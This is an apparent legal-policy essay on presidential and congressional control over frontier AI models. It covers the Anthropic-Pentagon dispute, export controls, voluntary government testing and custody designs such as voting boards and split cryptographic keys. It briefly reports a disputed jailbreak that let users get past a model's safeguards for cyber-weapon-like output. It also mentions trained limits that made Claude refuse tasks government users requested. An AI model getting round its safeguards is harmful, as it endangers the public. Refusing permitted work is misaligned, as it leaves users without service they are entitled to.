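Hegseth claimed that the "Commander-in-Chief and the American people alone" decide what the armed forces do. As a complaint about Anthropic, this depends on whether the company could stop an operation, and Lin found that it could not. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot change or switch off a model it has delivered. The two exclusions were contractual promises that it had no technical means to enforce. The company had given up custody of the deployed copy and kept only a say in the rules for its use.

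The government had better evidence than that finding suggests. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company would have considered exceptions but wanted commanders to call in real time to ask for them. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operations beyond its usage policies. Still, a commander who has to call a supplier during an operation has lost some control. The D.C. Circuit was also concerned about limits trained into Claude that had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. In one of these incidents, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

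Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the government's case more carefully. He agrees that national security should not end judicial review, but says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, but it does not explain why contractors should have to stop doing unrelated business with the company.

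At the May hearing, Rao called the model "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government had conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other such model. If unpredictability is the danger, the Pentagon should worry just as much about the suppliers that accepted its terms.

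The claim is weakest against Congress, which Hegseth left out of his sentence. The D.C. Circuit held that Congress had given the secretary the power to exclude a supplier, not that the president's military powers entitled him to Anthropic's model on his own terms. In Jackson's scheme, the exclusion is therefore an act authorized by Congress, and Congress can withdraw that authority. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that next year's defense bill would forbid labeling a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. If that became law, a president who repeated the designation would have to argue that the power was his alone.

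The Pentagon also concedes that the law limits it by demanding "all lawful uses", which excludes whatever Congress forbids. But Congress has forbidden rather little, which was Anthropic's difficulty. Recent defense acts mostly require reporting. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it changes its directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. It also declares that AI should not compromise the principle that humans carry out a president's nuclear decisions, but only as a statement of policy. Neither act bans the autonomous warfare that Anthropic's terms excluded.

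The phrase "all lawful uses" also does not specify who decides what is lawful. In practice government lawyers decide first, often in secret, so a supplier that accepts the phrase is relying on their judgment. The opinions of 2001 to 2003 are a warning about how they may exercise it.

### Could a president be prosecuted for the order?

*Trump v. United States* (2024) made criminal prosecution a much less likely response to a president who orders something illegal. The Supreme Court held that a former president has absolute immunity for using his core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for his other official acts. Prosecutors can overcome the presumption only by showing that the case would not intrude on the authority and functions of the executive branch. A president has no immunity for unofficial acts.

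The majority did not decide whether military command is a core power. In her dissent, Sotomayor said that a president who ordered Navy commandos to assassinate a political rival would now be immune. A prosecutor could answer that such an order is plainly outside a president's authority, but judges may not ask about the president's motives. That rule would do much to protect a president who misused an AI system, because many improper orders look routine unless judges can examine the reasons for them. For example, a search of citizens' records may be a counterterrorism measure or an attack on the opposition, depending on its purpose.

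The president's immunity does not make the order lawful. Courts can block it, Congress can impeach him, and the people who carry it out do not share his immunity. But he can pardon them for federal crimes, and he could promise to do so in advance. A custodian would then risk little by obeying the order, but would risk her job by refusing.

### Four orders to a custodian

Suppose the Energy Department holds the weights of a frontier model and the president sends the custodian four orders. The table applies Jackson's categories to each order.

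| Order | If no statute forbids it | If a statute forbids it | The law today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack a foreign military's network | Authorized or silence | Forbidden, but with a serious claim to preclusive power | Mostly authorized |
| Search Americans' messages and records | Silence | Forbidden, with a weak claim | Forbidden for most wiretaps without a court order; silence for much purchased data |
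| Help troops identify and control protesters | Silence, or authorized in an insurrection | Forbidden, with a weak claim | Forbidden unless an exception applies |
| Delete the access logs | Silence | Forbidden, with almost no claim | Forbidden if the logs are federal records |

The president's claim is strongest for the cyberattack. A 2018 defense act recognized that the Defense Department may conduct secret military operations in cyberspace. If Congress barred using this model for such operations, the two sides could repeat their arguments over nuclear first use. Congress would again have its strongest argument if the attack would start a war, or if Congress had denied the military any access to the model.

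The commander-in-chief claim has little bearing on domestic surveillance. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 1972 that the government needs a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, even for national security. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 set up a special court for foreign intelligence and made unauthorized electronic surveillance a crime. The Bush administration secretly bypassed that court after September 11 and later cited the president's military powers. No appeals court decided whether those powers justified the program, and Congress legalized much of it in 2008. But the Act does not cover data that agencies buy from commercial brokers. A model that combined purchased location records with social media posts could reveal as much as a wiretap, and unless other privacy laws applied, the custodian might have no statute to cite in refusing such a use.

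Congress has legislated on the subject of the third order since the nineteenth century. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The Insurrection Act allows it in some emergencies and leaves much of the judgment to the president, so by invoking it he could turn a forbidden order into an authorized one. Courts do not always defer to him. In December 2025, in *Trump v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court refused to let Trump deploy the National Guard around Chicago while a lawsuit continued, because the government had not identified a law allowing the military to enforce the law there.

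The 1878 Act covers soldiers, however, so a civilian agency could ask the model for the same list of protesters without violating the Act. The First Amendment would still forbid punishing people for peaceful protest, whichever category the order belonged to. A statute written for AI would therefore have to restrict what the model does, regardless of which agency asks.

The last order, to delete the access logs, is the easiest case. Deleting logs does not direct any forces, and the Federal Records Act already forbids agencies to destroy records without following its procedures. A president who feared that an enemy would read the logs could classify them instead. Congress should still say expressly that access logs are records, because an agency could otherwise treat them as temporary technical files and delete them on a schedule.

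This order to delete the logs could also decide what happens to the other three. People who suspect secret surveillance often lose in court because they cannot prove that the government watched them. Prosecutors might be unable to use the logs against the president himself, because *Trump v. United States* bars them from using immune official acts as evidence. Congress could still use the logs in an impeachment, and courts could use them in cases against subordinates. If the custodian obeys the order, those cases may never begin.

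## What do the president's foreign-affairs and secrecy powers add?

The commander-in-chief power covers the armed forces, so it helps a president little when he wants to give an ally a copy of a model, keep its abilities secret or stop foreigners from using it. For those purposes, executive branch lawyers rely on the claims that the president conducts foreign relations and that he controls national-security information. The foreign-relations claim is much weaker than presidents have often suggested, at least once Congress has passed a law on the subject. The claim over information is stronger, and a president could use it to deny a custodian access to the assets she guards. But most of the Trump administration's efforts to control frontier AI in 2026 relied on powers delegated by Congress or on requests that companies cooperate, rather than on either claim.

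### The "sole organ" claim

In 1934, while Bolivia and Paraguay were fighting over the Chaco region, Congress authorized Franklin Roosevelt to ban American arms sales to both countries, and he did. Prosecutors then charged the Curtiss-Wright Export Corporation with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia. The company argued that Congress could not give the president so much of its lawmaking power. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), the Supreme Court rejected that argument 7 to 1, reasoning that Congress may give a president more discretion in foreign affairs than in domestic ones.

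That was enough to decide the case, but Justice George Sutherland also called the president the "sole organ of the federal government in the field of international relations" and wrote that this power did not depend on an act of Congress. He took the phrase "sole organ" from a speech that John Marshall gave as a congressman in 1800. Marshall was defending John Adams's decision to hand a sailor accused of murder over to Britain, as a treaty provided. He argued that the president speaks for the country and carries out its treaties. He did not claim that a president could make foreign policy against a statute.

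Executive branch lawyers have quoted Sutherland ever since. But Roosevelt had Congress's permission, so the case could not settle what a president may do without that permission, let alone against Congress's orders. Robert Jackson made this point in his opinion in the steel seizure case.

### One exclusive power

In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a 2002 law that let American citizens born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace in their passports. The State Department had refused to do this because the United States then took no position on who was sovereign over the city. The Court held that the president alone decides whether to recognize a foreign state and its territory, and that Congress cannot make him contradict his position in a passport. Chief Justice Roberts dissented, noting that the Court had never before accepted a president's direct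 defiance of a statute in foreign affairs.

The government had asked for much more, citing *Curtiss-Wright* for an exclusive presidential power over diplomatic relations generally. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, declined to recognize that power and said that foreign policy remains subject to the "ordinary controls and checks of Congress."

Suppose the Energy Department holds the weights of a frontier model and the president wants to give Britain a copy. He can negotiate terms with the prime minister, and Congress cannot conduct those talks for him. But he needs Congress's authority to give the weights away, because they are federal property, and exports fall under Congress's power over foreign commerce. If a statute forbade the transfer, he would have to persuade a court that sending the weights abroad is as exclusively his decision as recognizing a foreign state. *Zivotofsky*,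 which upheld the president's exclusive recognition power, gives him little help with that. The case might matter if Congress tried to use a law on sharing AI to declare Taiwan a sovereign state.

### How Congress controls nuclear sharing

The history of nuclear cooperation is even less helpful to such a president. Britain had helped to develop the atomic bomb, and Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed to go on working together after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut the British off anyway. Eisenhower asked Congress to loosen the restrictions rather than claiming a right to ignore them. Congress did so in 1954 and 1958, and the two countries then signed an agreement to cooperate on nuclear weapons.

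Section 123 of the 1954 Act, which Congress tightened in 1978, requires the United States to have an agreement with a country before supplying it with civilian reactors or fuel. For most countries, the agreement must meet nine conditions. For example, the partner must accept international inspections of all its nuclear activities and get American consent before passing the material on or reprocessing it.

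The president sends the agreement to Congress, which has 90 days of continuous session to review it. If the agreement meets every condition, it takes effect unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it. An agreement that doesn't meet every condition needs Congress to vote for it, as George W. Bush's agreement with India did in 2008.

A president can veto a resolution of disapproval, which weakens this control, so most of the restraint comes from the nine conditions and from having to show Congress the text. Still, presidents have worked within this system for decades in a field that combines diplomacy, secrecy and weapons. It would be hard to argue that Congress may set terms for sharing reactor fuel but not model weights.

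The United States can demand its nuclear material back if the partner tests a bomb, but a similar condition would be of little use for AI because the government could not be sure of getting back every copy of a file. An agreement for remote access would be safer, because the president could cut off access by closing an account.

### Secrets and clearances

Presidents have a better claim to control secrets. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy had denied a security clearance to Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine base, because of old criminal convictions and a past drinking problem. It then fired him because his job required a clearance. Egan appealed to a board that hears federal employees' complaints, but the Supreme Court held that the board could not review whether the Navy had been right to deny the clearance. The Court added that the president's authority to classify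 information and control access to it comes primarily from the Constitution and exists "quite apart from any explicit congressional grant."

Admirers of *Egan* tend to leave out its limits. The case was about what Congress had authorized the Merit Systems Protection Board to do, and the Court said that judges are reluctant to intervene "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise." That wording implies that Congress has some say. Even if the president has inherent power to protect secrets when Congress is silent, that power does not necessarily override a statute.

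Under *Egan*, a president could easily classify what the National Security Agency (NSA) learns by testing a model, but would have more trouble classifying what the developer already knows. Barack Obama's 2009 order on classification covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced for it, so a company's own test results would normally fall outside it. A new order could define the category more broadly, but an attempt to silence a company about its own product would raise First Amendment problems, and the president would probably need a statute.

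Congress has passed one such statute, the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside the government. In 1979 the government used the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after other publications had printed similar material. A comparable law for AI would reach thousands of private researchers, and the government would have even more trouble enforcing it.

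The president's power to revoke security clearances is the greatest threat to an insulated custodian. Even if a court upheld a law protecting her from dismissal, the president could revoke her clearance. She would keep her title and salary, but she could no longer enter the vault, read access requests or see the logs. Her deputy, who still had a clearance, would do the work.

In December 1953, Eisenhower similarly ordered a "blank wall" between all secret information and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime bomb laboratory and still advised the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission did not vote to end Oppenheimer's clearance until the following June, after a hearing. The president could remove commissioners only for cause, but that protection did not prevent him from cutting off their adviser's access before they voted.

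Courts will hear a claim that the government revoked a clearance for an unconstitutional reason. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked the Trump administration from summarily revoking the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, to punish him for representing the government's opponents. A custodian would have a weaker case than Zaid, because under *Garcetti* the First Amendment would not protect objections she made as part of her job. Congress could require notice and a hearing before she lost access. No court has decided whether a president must obey such a law, and he could cite *Egan* to argue that he need not.

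### Powers on loan from Congress

Inherent power matters less in practice than these cases suggest, because Congress has already delegated so much power to the president. A president is in the strongest of Jackson's categories when a statute authorizes what he does. In its main actions of 2025 and 2026, the administration seldom had to rely on the Constitution alone.

| Action | Source of the power |
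|---|---|
| Emergency tariffs on most imports, 2025 | A 1977 emergency statute, which the Supreme Court later held did not authorize them |
| Excluding Anthropic from Pentagon work, March 2026 | Two procurement statutes |
| Testing new models before release, June 2 order | The companies' consent and the agencies' existing powers |
| Restricting Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations |
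| Renaming AI in official documents, September 29 order | The president's authority to direct his own agencies |

When a president relies on power delegated by statute, a court can decide that the statute does not go that far. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" imports, among other things. Trump used it to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held, 6 to 3, that the Act's power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them. The government had conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, so its defense of the tariffs depended on the statute.

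Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett added that a president who claims an extraordinary power needs clear authorization from Congress, even in an emergency or in foreign affairs. The three other justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Justice Kavanaugh, in dissent, argued that the stricter test does not apply in foreign affairs. The decision therefore gives lower courts no majority rule for AI, but it suggests that six justices will read an old emergency statute closely when a president relies on a general word in it to claim a large new power.

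The 1977 Act still lets a president block and prohibit dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether the administration could have used the Act against Anthropic. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the Act exempts "informational materials," which may include a model's answers, and the existing emergency order on information technology was designed for imports. The essay concludes that the Act would have given the administration an even weaker legal basis than the one it chose.

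### Executive Order 14409

Trump's order of June 2, 2026 created a system for testing frontier models without claiming any power to require testing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations. The NSA director then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model." Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners," and may work with the government to choose those partners.

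The government's window therefore comes before even a limited release, and the public may wait longer. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a rejected draft from May would have allowed 90 days, while some industry officials had wanted 14.

The order says that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model. The law firm Ropes & Gray doubted that the system would stay so mild. Its *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the system as voluntary in form but as building "significant institutional architecture," including the NSA's benchmarks and a government-managed review period.

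Nobody in this system is insulated from the president. Trump dismissed a director of the NSA in April 2025, and he could dismiss the next one over a decision to exempt a model. The order tells agencies to respect companies' confidentiality and intellectual property, but it also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company whose secrets leaked would need to rely on a contract or some other law. The order can also be revoked. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked on the day he returned to office.

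According to the same review, the order did not define a covered frontier model, relied on existing budgets, and let developers decline to take part. Three days later Trump signed a separate memorandum directing the national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff.

### The letter of June 12

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign national could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world, including inside the United States. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone.

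The letter was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. Commerce can send one privately and with immediate effect, without first seeking public comment. It had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) said the tool was not new but called the order's breadth unprecedented.

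The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of the reason, but both agreed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. David Sacks, who had left the White House, gave the government's side. He said a company that both Anthropic and the government trusted had shown that the jailbreak gave users something that worked like a cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. News reports identified the trusted company as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

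Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known about them before Fable's release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had them too. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, described both accounts three days after the letter and thought the facts were still unclear.

The accounts differ on facts that a test could settle, such as what the jailbroken model could do that competing models could not. Anthropic had a commercial reason to minimize the problem. The administration had been fighting the company over the Pentagon's terms since February, and reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But the warning seems to have come from a business partner with a stake in Anthropic's success, which makes it harder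 to dismiss the order as revenge.

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. The letter cited two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce is supposed to identify such technologies through a process that includes public comment, so a challenger could have questioned whether frontier models had gone through it. The other is a regulation aimed at military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about those users. But the restriction went far beyond them and covered every foreigner, including Canadian paralegals and Anthropic's own foreign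 researchers.

Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company and Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5, but he did not mention Fable 5. For a few days, chosen organizations could use Mythos 5, the stronger model, while the public could not use Fable 5, which had more safeguards. Commerce withdrew the directive on June 30, eighteen days after sending it and a week after the lawsuit was filed.

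### Is remote access an export?

Whether the directive was lawful depends largely on the meaning of "export." Sending an item out of the country is an export. The rules also treat "releasing" controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export.

Model weights fit these rules fairly well because they are the technology itself. If a foreign engineer at Anthropic works directly with the weights, the company is probably releasing technology to her, but an ordinary customer never receives the weights.

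Commerce's past statements favor Anthropic. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026, the department's export-control bureau advised that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. The department explained in a 2016 rule that potential access alone to a technology does not count as a release. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to foreign users of this kind. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought Commerce lacked the power. The bill is only modest evidence, because legislators sometimes write a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims. The advisory opinions carry more weight because the software industry relied on them for years.

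Commerce could answer that AI differs from ordinary software because of distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival on the answers. Access would then be a slow way of taking the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though skilled engineers can sometimes work backward from it to the source code. The essay argues that if that possibility does not make object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answer one. The comparison would be somewhat weaker if distillation turned out to be much easier than reverse engineering.

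Rozenshtein raised a narrower theory based on the rules' definition of technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Under this theory, when a model writes working attack code for a foreign customer, that answer may be an export, whether or not the weights are exported. This could justify controls on dangerous answers, and perhaps a wider ban if the company's filters could not stop them. But the letter named the two models and identified no controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

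Under the law in June, Commerce had a good case for controlling the weights and the foreign employees who handle them, but a poor one for cutting off ordinary users. Yet the restriction on users caused nearly all the damage. Commerce could strengthen its case by publishing a rule specifying which capabilities it means to control, and Congress could settle the question by passing the bill.

A court might not have reached the question quickly in any case. The 2018 Act exempts these decisions from the general statute on judicial review of agencies. A challenger can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but cannot argue only that its reasons were poor.

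### From voluntary testing to approved lists

Other developers adjusted at once, including OpenAI, which held back the general release of GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day of the partial exemption. OpenAI had shown the models to the government, which asked it to release them first to a small group of partners. It did so after giving officials the partners' names. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

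By July, Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly needed the government's approval for their lists of partners. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, summarized a CNBC report that relied on two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic had been choosing who could use Mythos through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar program called Daybreak. The White House said that participation was voluntary and has denied that it approves releases.

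That denial may be narrowly accurate, since no published rule requires approval and a company could presumably release a model without it. But cooperation is voluntary only in form, because any developer considering such a release would remember that Commerce had shut down two of Anthropic's models with a letter that took effect within hours.

The June 2 order gave agencies until August 1 to finish the testing process and the voluntary framework. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported on August 7 that many details were confidential. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.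 For nuclear cooperation with other countries, by contrast, Congress reads each agreement before it takes effect.

Trump's next steps had less legal content. On September 29 he signed an order making "super intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). An executive order cannot change a statute's definition of AI, but agencies could use a new definition to decide which models their own rules cover.

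The same day, Trump and leaders of six companies signed a two-page accord. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of protection that developers of frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior, including whether it breaks into other systems.
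2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The outside auditor and the board committee are useful because they give someone other than the engineers a duty to look for trouble. But the accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance likewise praised working with the companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). All four layers apply to the companies, and none would let an auditor examine how the government chooses who may use a model or what its own agencies do with one.

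### Fast action, secret standards

The June directive is the closest the country has come to a live test of presidential control over a frontier model, and it supports part of the case for such control. If Sacks was right about the danger, the administration stopped it on a Friday evening, while a board might have needed longer to assemble a quorum. The directive was also reversible, unlike a release of weights, and Commerce did restore access. Requiring a second person's consent is therefore easier to defend for releasing a model, or for putting it to a dangerous new use, than for switching it off.

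The need to act quickly does not explain why the order was so broad. It covered Anthropic's foreign employees, which risked excluding some of the researchers who could have repaired the safeguards. Urgency also doesn't explain why the restriction lasted eighteen days without a published finding. An emergency justifies acting before the evidence is complete, but officials can still write down what they know and let someone check it the following week.

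The missing standard is a larger problem, because without one neither a judge nor a rival developer can tell whether Anthropic's model was unusually dangerous or the Pentagon particularly disliked its management. The uncertainty gives the White House power, because a company that does not know what is allowed will ask permission. Government control of access also creates the danger, described earlier, that officials will have a better model than everyone who might check them.

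Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had called for government power to block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protection against political favoritism. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to set standards and a defined process. Just Security warned that without broader rules, Commerce may be left with only private, one-off directives. All three accept that someone in government should be able to stop a release, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the president's subordinates should do it without a published rule.

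Defenders of presidential control have as much reason as anyone to want that rule, because their argument depends on voters knowing who made a decision. A president who openly licensed frontier models would be answerable for each license. Under the 2026 arrangement, if an approved partner misuses a model, the White House can say that the developer chose its customers voluntarily, and the developer can say that the government approved the list. Hamilton heard New York's governor and his council blame each other in the same way.

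## Which legal and technical limits on custody could survive?

In 1833 Andrew Jackson wanted to take the government's money out of the Second Bank of the United States, but a statute gave that decision to the secretary of the treasury. Jackson moved one reluctant secretary to the State Department and fired the next, William Duane, for refusing to sign the order. While the Senate was away he appointed Roger Taney, who signed within days. The Senate rejected Taney nine months later, but the money stayed out of the Bank.

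Limits on the custody of an AI model would have to withstand a president as determined as Jackson. We assume that he can fire any principal officer who exercises executive power. He can also order the custodian to act, or declare an emergency and claim that the usual rules no longer apply.

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, declaring a national emergency activates powers that Congress has written into other statutes, more than a hundred of them, but suspends no other law by itself. A declaration would help a president against a custodian mainly if the custody statute had a loose emergency exception, or if another statute let him commandeer the model. Congress would then struggle to end the emergency, because the president can veto its resolution. Trump vetoed two such resolutions in 2019, when Congress tried to stop him from using an emergency to pay for a border wall.

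| Device | He fires the custodian | He orders her to act | He declares an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four votes of five to release | Holds until someone fills the seats | Holds while two members refuse | Holds unless the statute has an exception |
| Party balance | Fails, because he can leave seats empty | Little effect | Little effect |
| Senate confirmation | Slows him, unless he can use acting officials | No effect | No effect |
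| Protected inferior officer | Uncertain | Her superior can overrule her | Same |
| Purpose limits | The limit outlasts her | Makes the order unlawful | Depends on the exceptions |
| Court approval | Holds, because he cannot fire judges | Strong for searches, doubtful for military operations | Usually lets him act first |
| Custody in Congress | Holds if Congress appoints the custodian | Congress can keep records but not veto a use | Same |
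| Private custody | He can end the contract but not fire the staff | Holds unless a statute compels the company | Weak if such a statute exists |
| Split keys | Holds if enough holders are out of his reach | Refusal works but may be illegal | Same |

### Voting rules

A minimum-vote rule withstands dismissals better than job protection does, because a president who wants a board to act needs to add votes, and firing members removes them. Congress can decide how many members of a federal board must agree before it acts. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign-finance law, has six seats and needs four votes to open an investigation. In the spring of 2025, after Trump fired one member and two others left, it had only three members and could not open any investigations.

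A president could argue that he can decide for the members without their votes, because they exercise his power. Attorneys general have disagreed about this for two centuries. In 1823 William Wirt advised James Monroe that a president must see that officers do their jobs honestly but may not do a job that Congress has assigned to a particular officer. Some later attorneys general have given presidents more room to direct what officers decide. A president could cite *Slaughter* in support, but that case was about dismissal and did not decide this question.

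A party-balance requirement is weak on its own, because a statute can stop a president from giving his own party another seat but can't make him fill the rest. It is stronger when combined with a rule that releasing a model takes four votes. If no party may hold more than three of five seats, the president's party then needs at least one outside vote to release a model. The president still chooses the nominees, though, and could look for an independent who agrees with him.

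### Firing two members of five

Suppose Congress puts the weights of a frontier model under a board of five Senate-confirmed members and requires four votes to release a copy to any agency. The president wants the military to have a copy. Three members agree and two refuse, so he fires the two who refused.

The president is worse off for now. A release requires four votes, so when all five seats were filled, any two members could block it, and he needed to persuade only one of them. Now only three members remain, too few to approve a release even if they all agree. If the Senate confirms one replacement, all four members will have to agree. If it confirms two, blocking a release will again take two members.

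The number of confirmations he needs depends on how many of the original members supported him:

| Original members who favor release | New supporters the Senate must confirm |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 4 |

In the last two cases, the president would have to fire more than two people. In every case, the Senate now holds the dismissed members' power to refuse.

How much that protects anyone depends on who controls the Senate. A simple majority has been enough to end debate on such nominees since 2013, and since the fall of 2025 the Senate has confirmed many lower-level nominees in large batches. A friendly Senate could supply the missing vote with little discussion. Trump will soon have a less friendly one, because Democrats retake Congress in January 2027, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *The strongest AI bills yet*. A hostile Senate could block his nominee by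 never holding a vote.

Senators might also vote on a nominee without knowing that a release depends on the result. Congress could require the board to tell the relevant committees about every pending request whenever a seat falls vacant.

If the law required "four-fifths of the members in office" instead of four votes, the three remaining members could release the model the same afternoon. Firing opponents would then be the quickest way to get a release approved.

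### Acting members

Taney's appointment shows how a president can get the signature he needs from an official before the Senate votes on that official. Today presidents usually rely on the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, which lets them fill many Senate-confirmed jobs temporarily with the office's first assistant, an official whom the Senate confirmed for a different job, or a senior employee of the same agency. These acting officials can usually serve for 210 days, and longer while a nomination is pending. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies when the president created the vacancy by firing someone.

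The Act excludes members of multi-member boards that govern independent agencies, so it should not help the president in the example. If Congress put the same board inside the Energy Department, the exclusion might not apply. An acting member could then cast the fourth vote on the day of the dismissals, before the Senate received a nomination.

A president may also claim the power to act without a statute. In February 2025, Trump dismissed the board of the Inter-American Foundation, a small federal aid agency, and the White House named an official, Pete Marocco, as acting chairman. Marocco held a board meeting by himself and made himself the foundation's president. In April, a federal judge ruled that Trump probably had no power to appoint him, and an appeals court refused to suspend her order. The foundation's previous president could return, but a court could not have taken back a copy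 of model weights.

Recess appointments, which Jackson used, are harder to make now. In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a Senate break of less than ten days is normally too short to allow them, and the Senate can avoid longer breaks by meeting for a few minutes every three days.

A board can also delegate its power. In December 2007 the National Labor Relations Board expected to lose members, so it delegated its authority to a group of three members. One of them left within days, and the other two decided almost 600 cases before the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that they lacked the power to do so. A custody statute should therefore allow only Senate-confirmed members to vote on a release and bar them from delegating the vote.

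### Locked or open

The dismissals in the example kept the model locked because opening it required four members to act. Congress could write the opposite rule, under which the president's request takes effect after 72 hours unless two members object. The president would then fire the two objectors, nobody else would object, and the model would open when the 72 hours ended. This rule prevents deadlock, but it rewards a president for emptying the board.

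Staying locked is the safer rule for copying weights or starting a dangerous new use, but a poor one for work already in progress. If a model is protecting the power grid when the board loses its quorum, it should continue under its existing permissions. Otherwise a president could shut off the country's defenses by firing someone, and an enemy could do so by killing or kidnapping two board members.

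A legal limit on custody also depends on people obeying it. The engineers who run the vault could hand over a copy of the model on the president's order without any vote, and a court might not learn of it until a month later.

### Splitting the key

Cryptography can keep the vault locked until enough custodians vote to open it. In 1979 Adi Shamir published a method of dividing a secret among several people so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it, while any smaller group learns nothing about it.

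The simplest version uses a straight line. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives one point on the line. Two people can draw the line through their points and find the secret. One person cannot, because a single point is consistent with a line through any height. To require four people, the method uses a curve that takes four points to determine:

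*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³

Here *s* is the secret, and a computer chooses the other three numbers at random. The five board members receive *f*(1) to *f*(5). Any four members can solve for *s* together. If only three pool their values, every possible value of *s* remains equally likely, provided the calculations use remainders after division by a large prime number.

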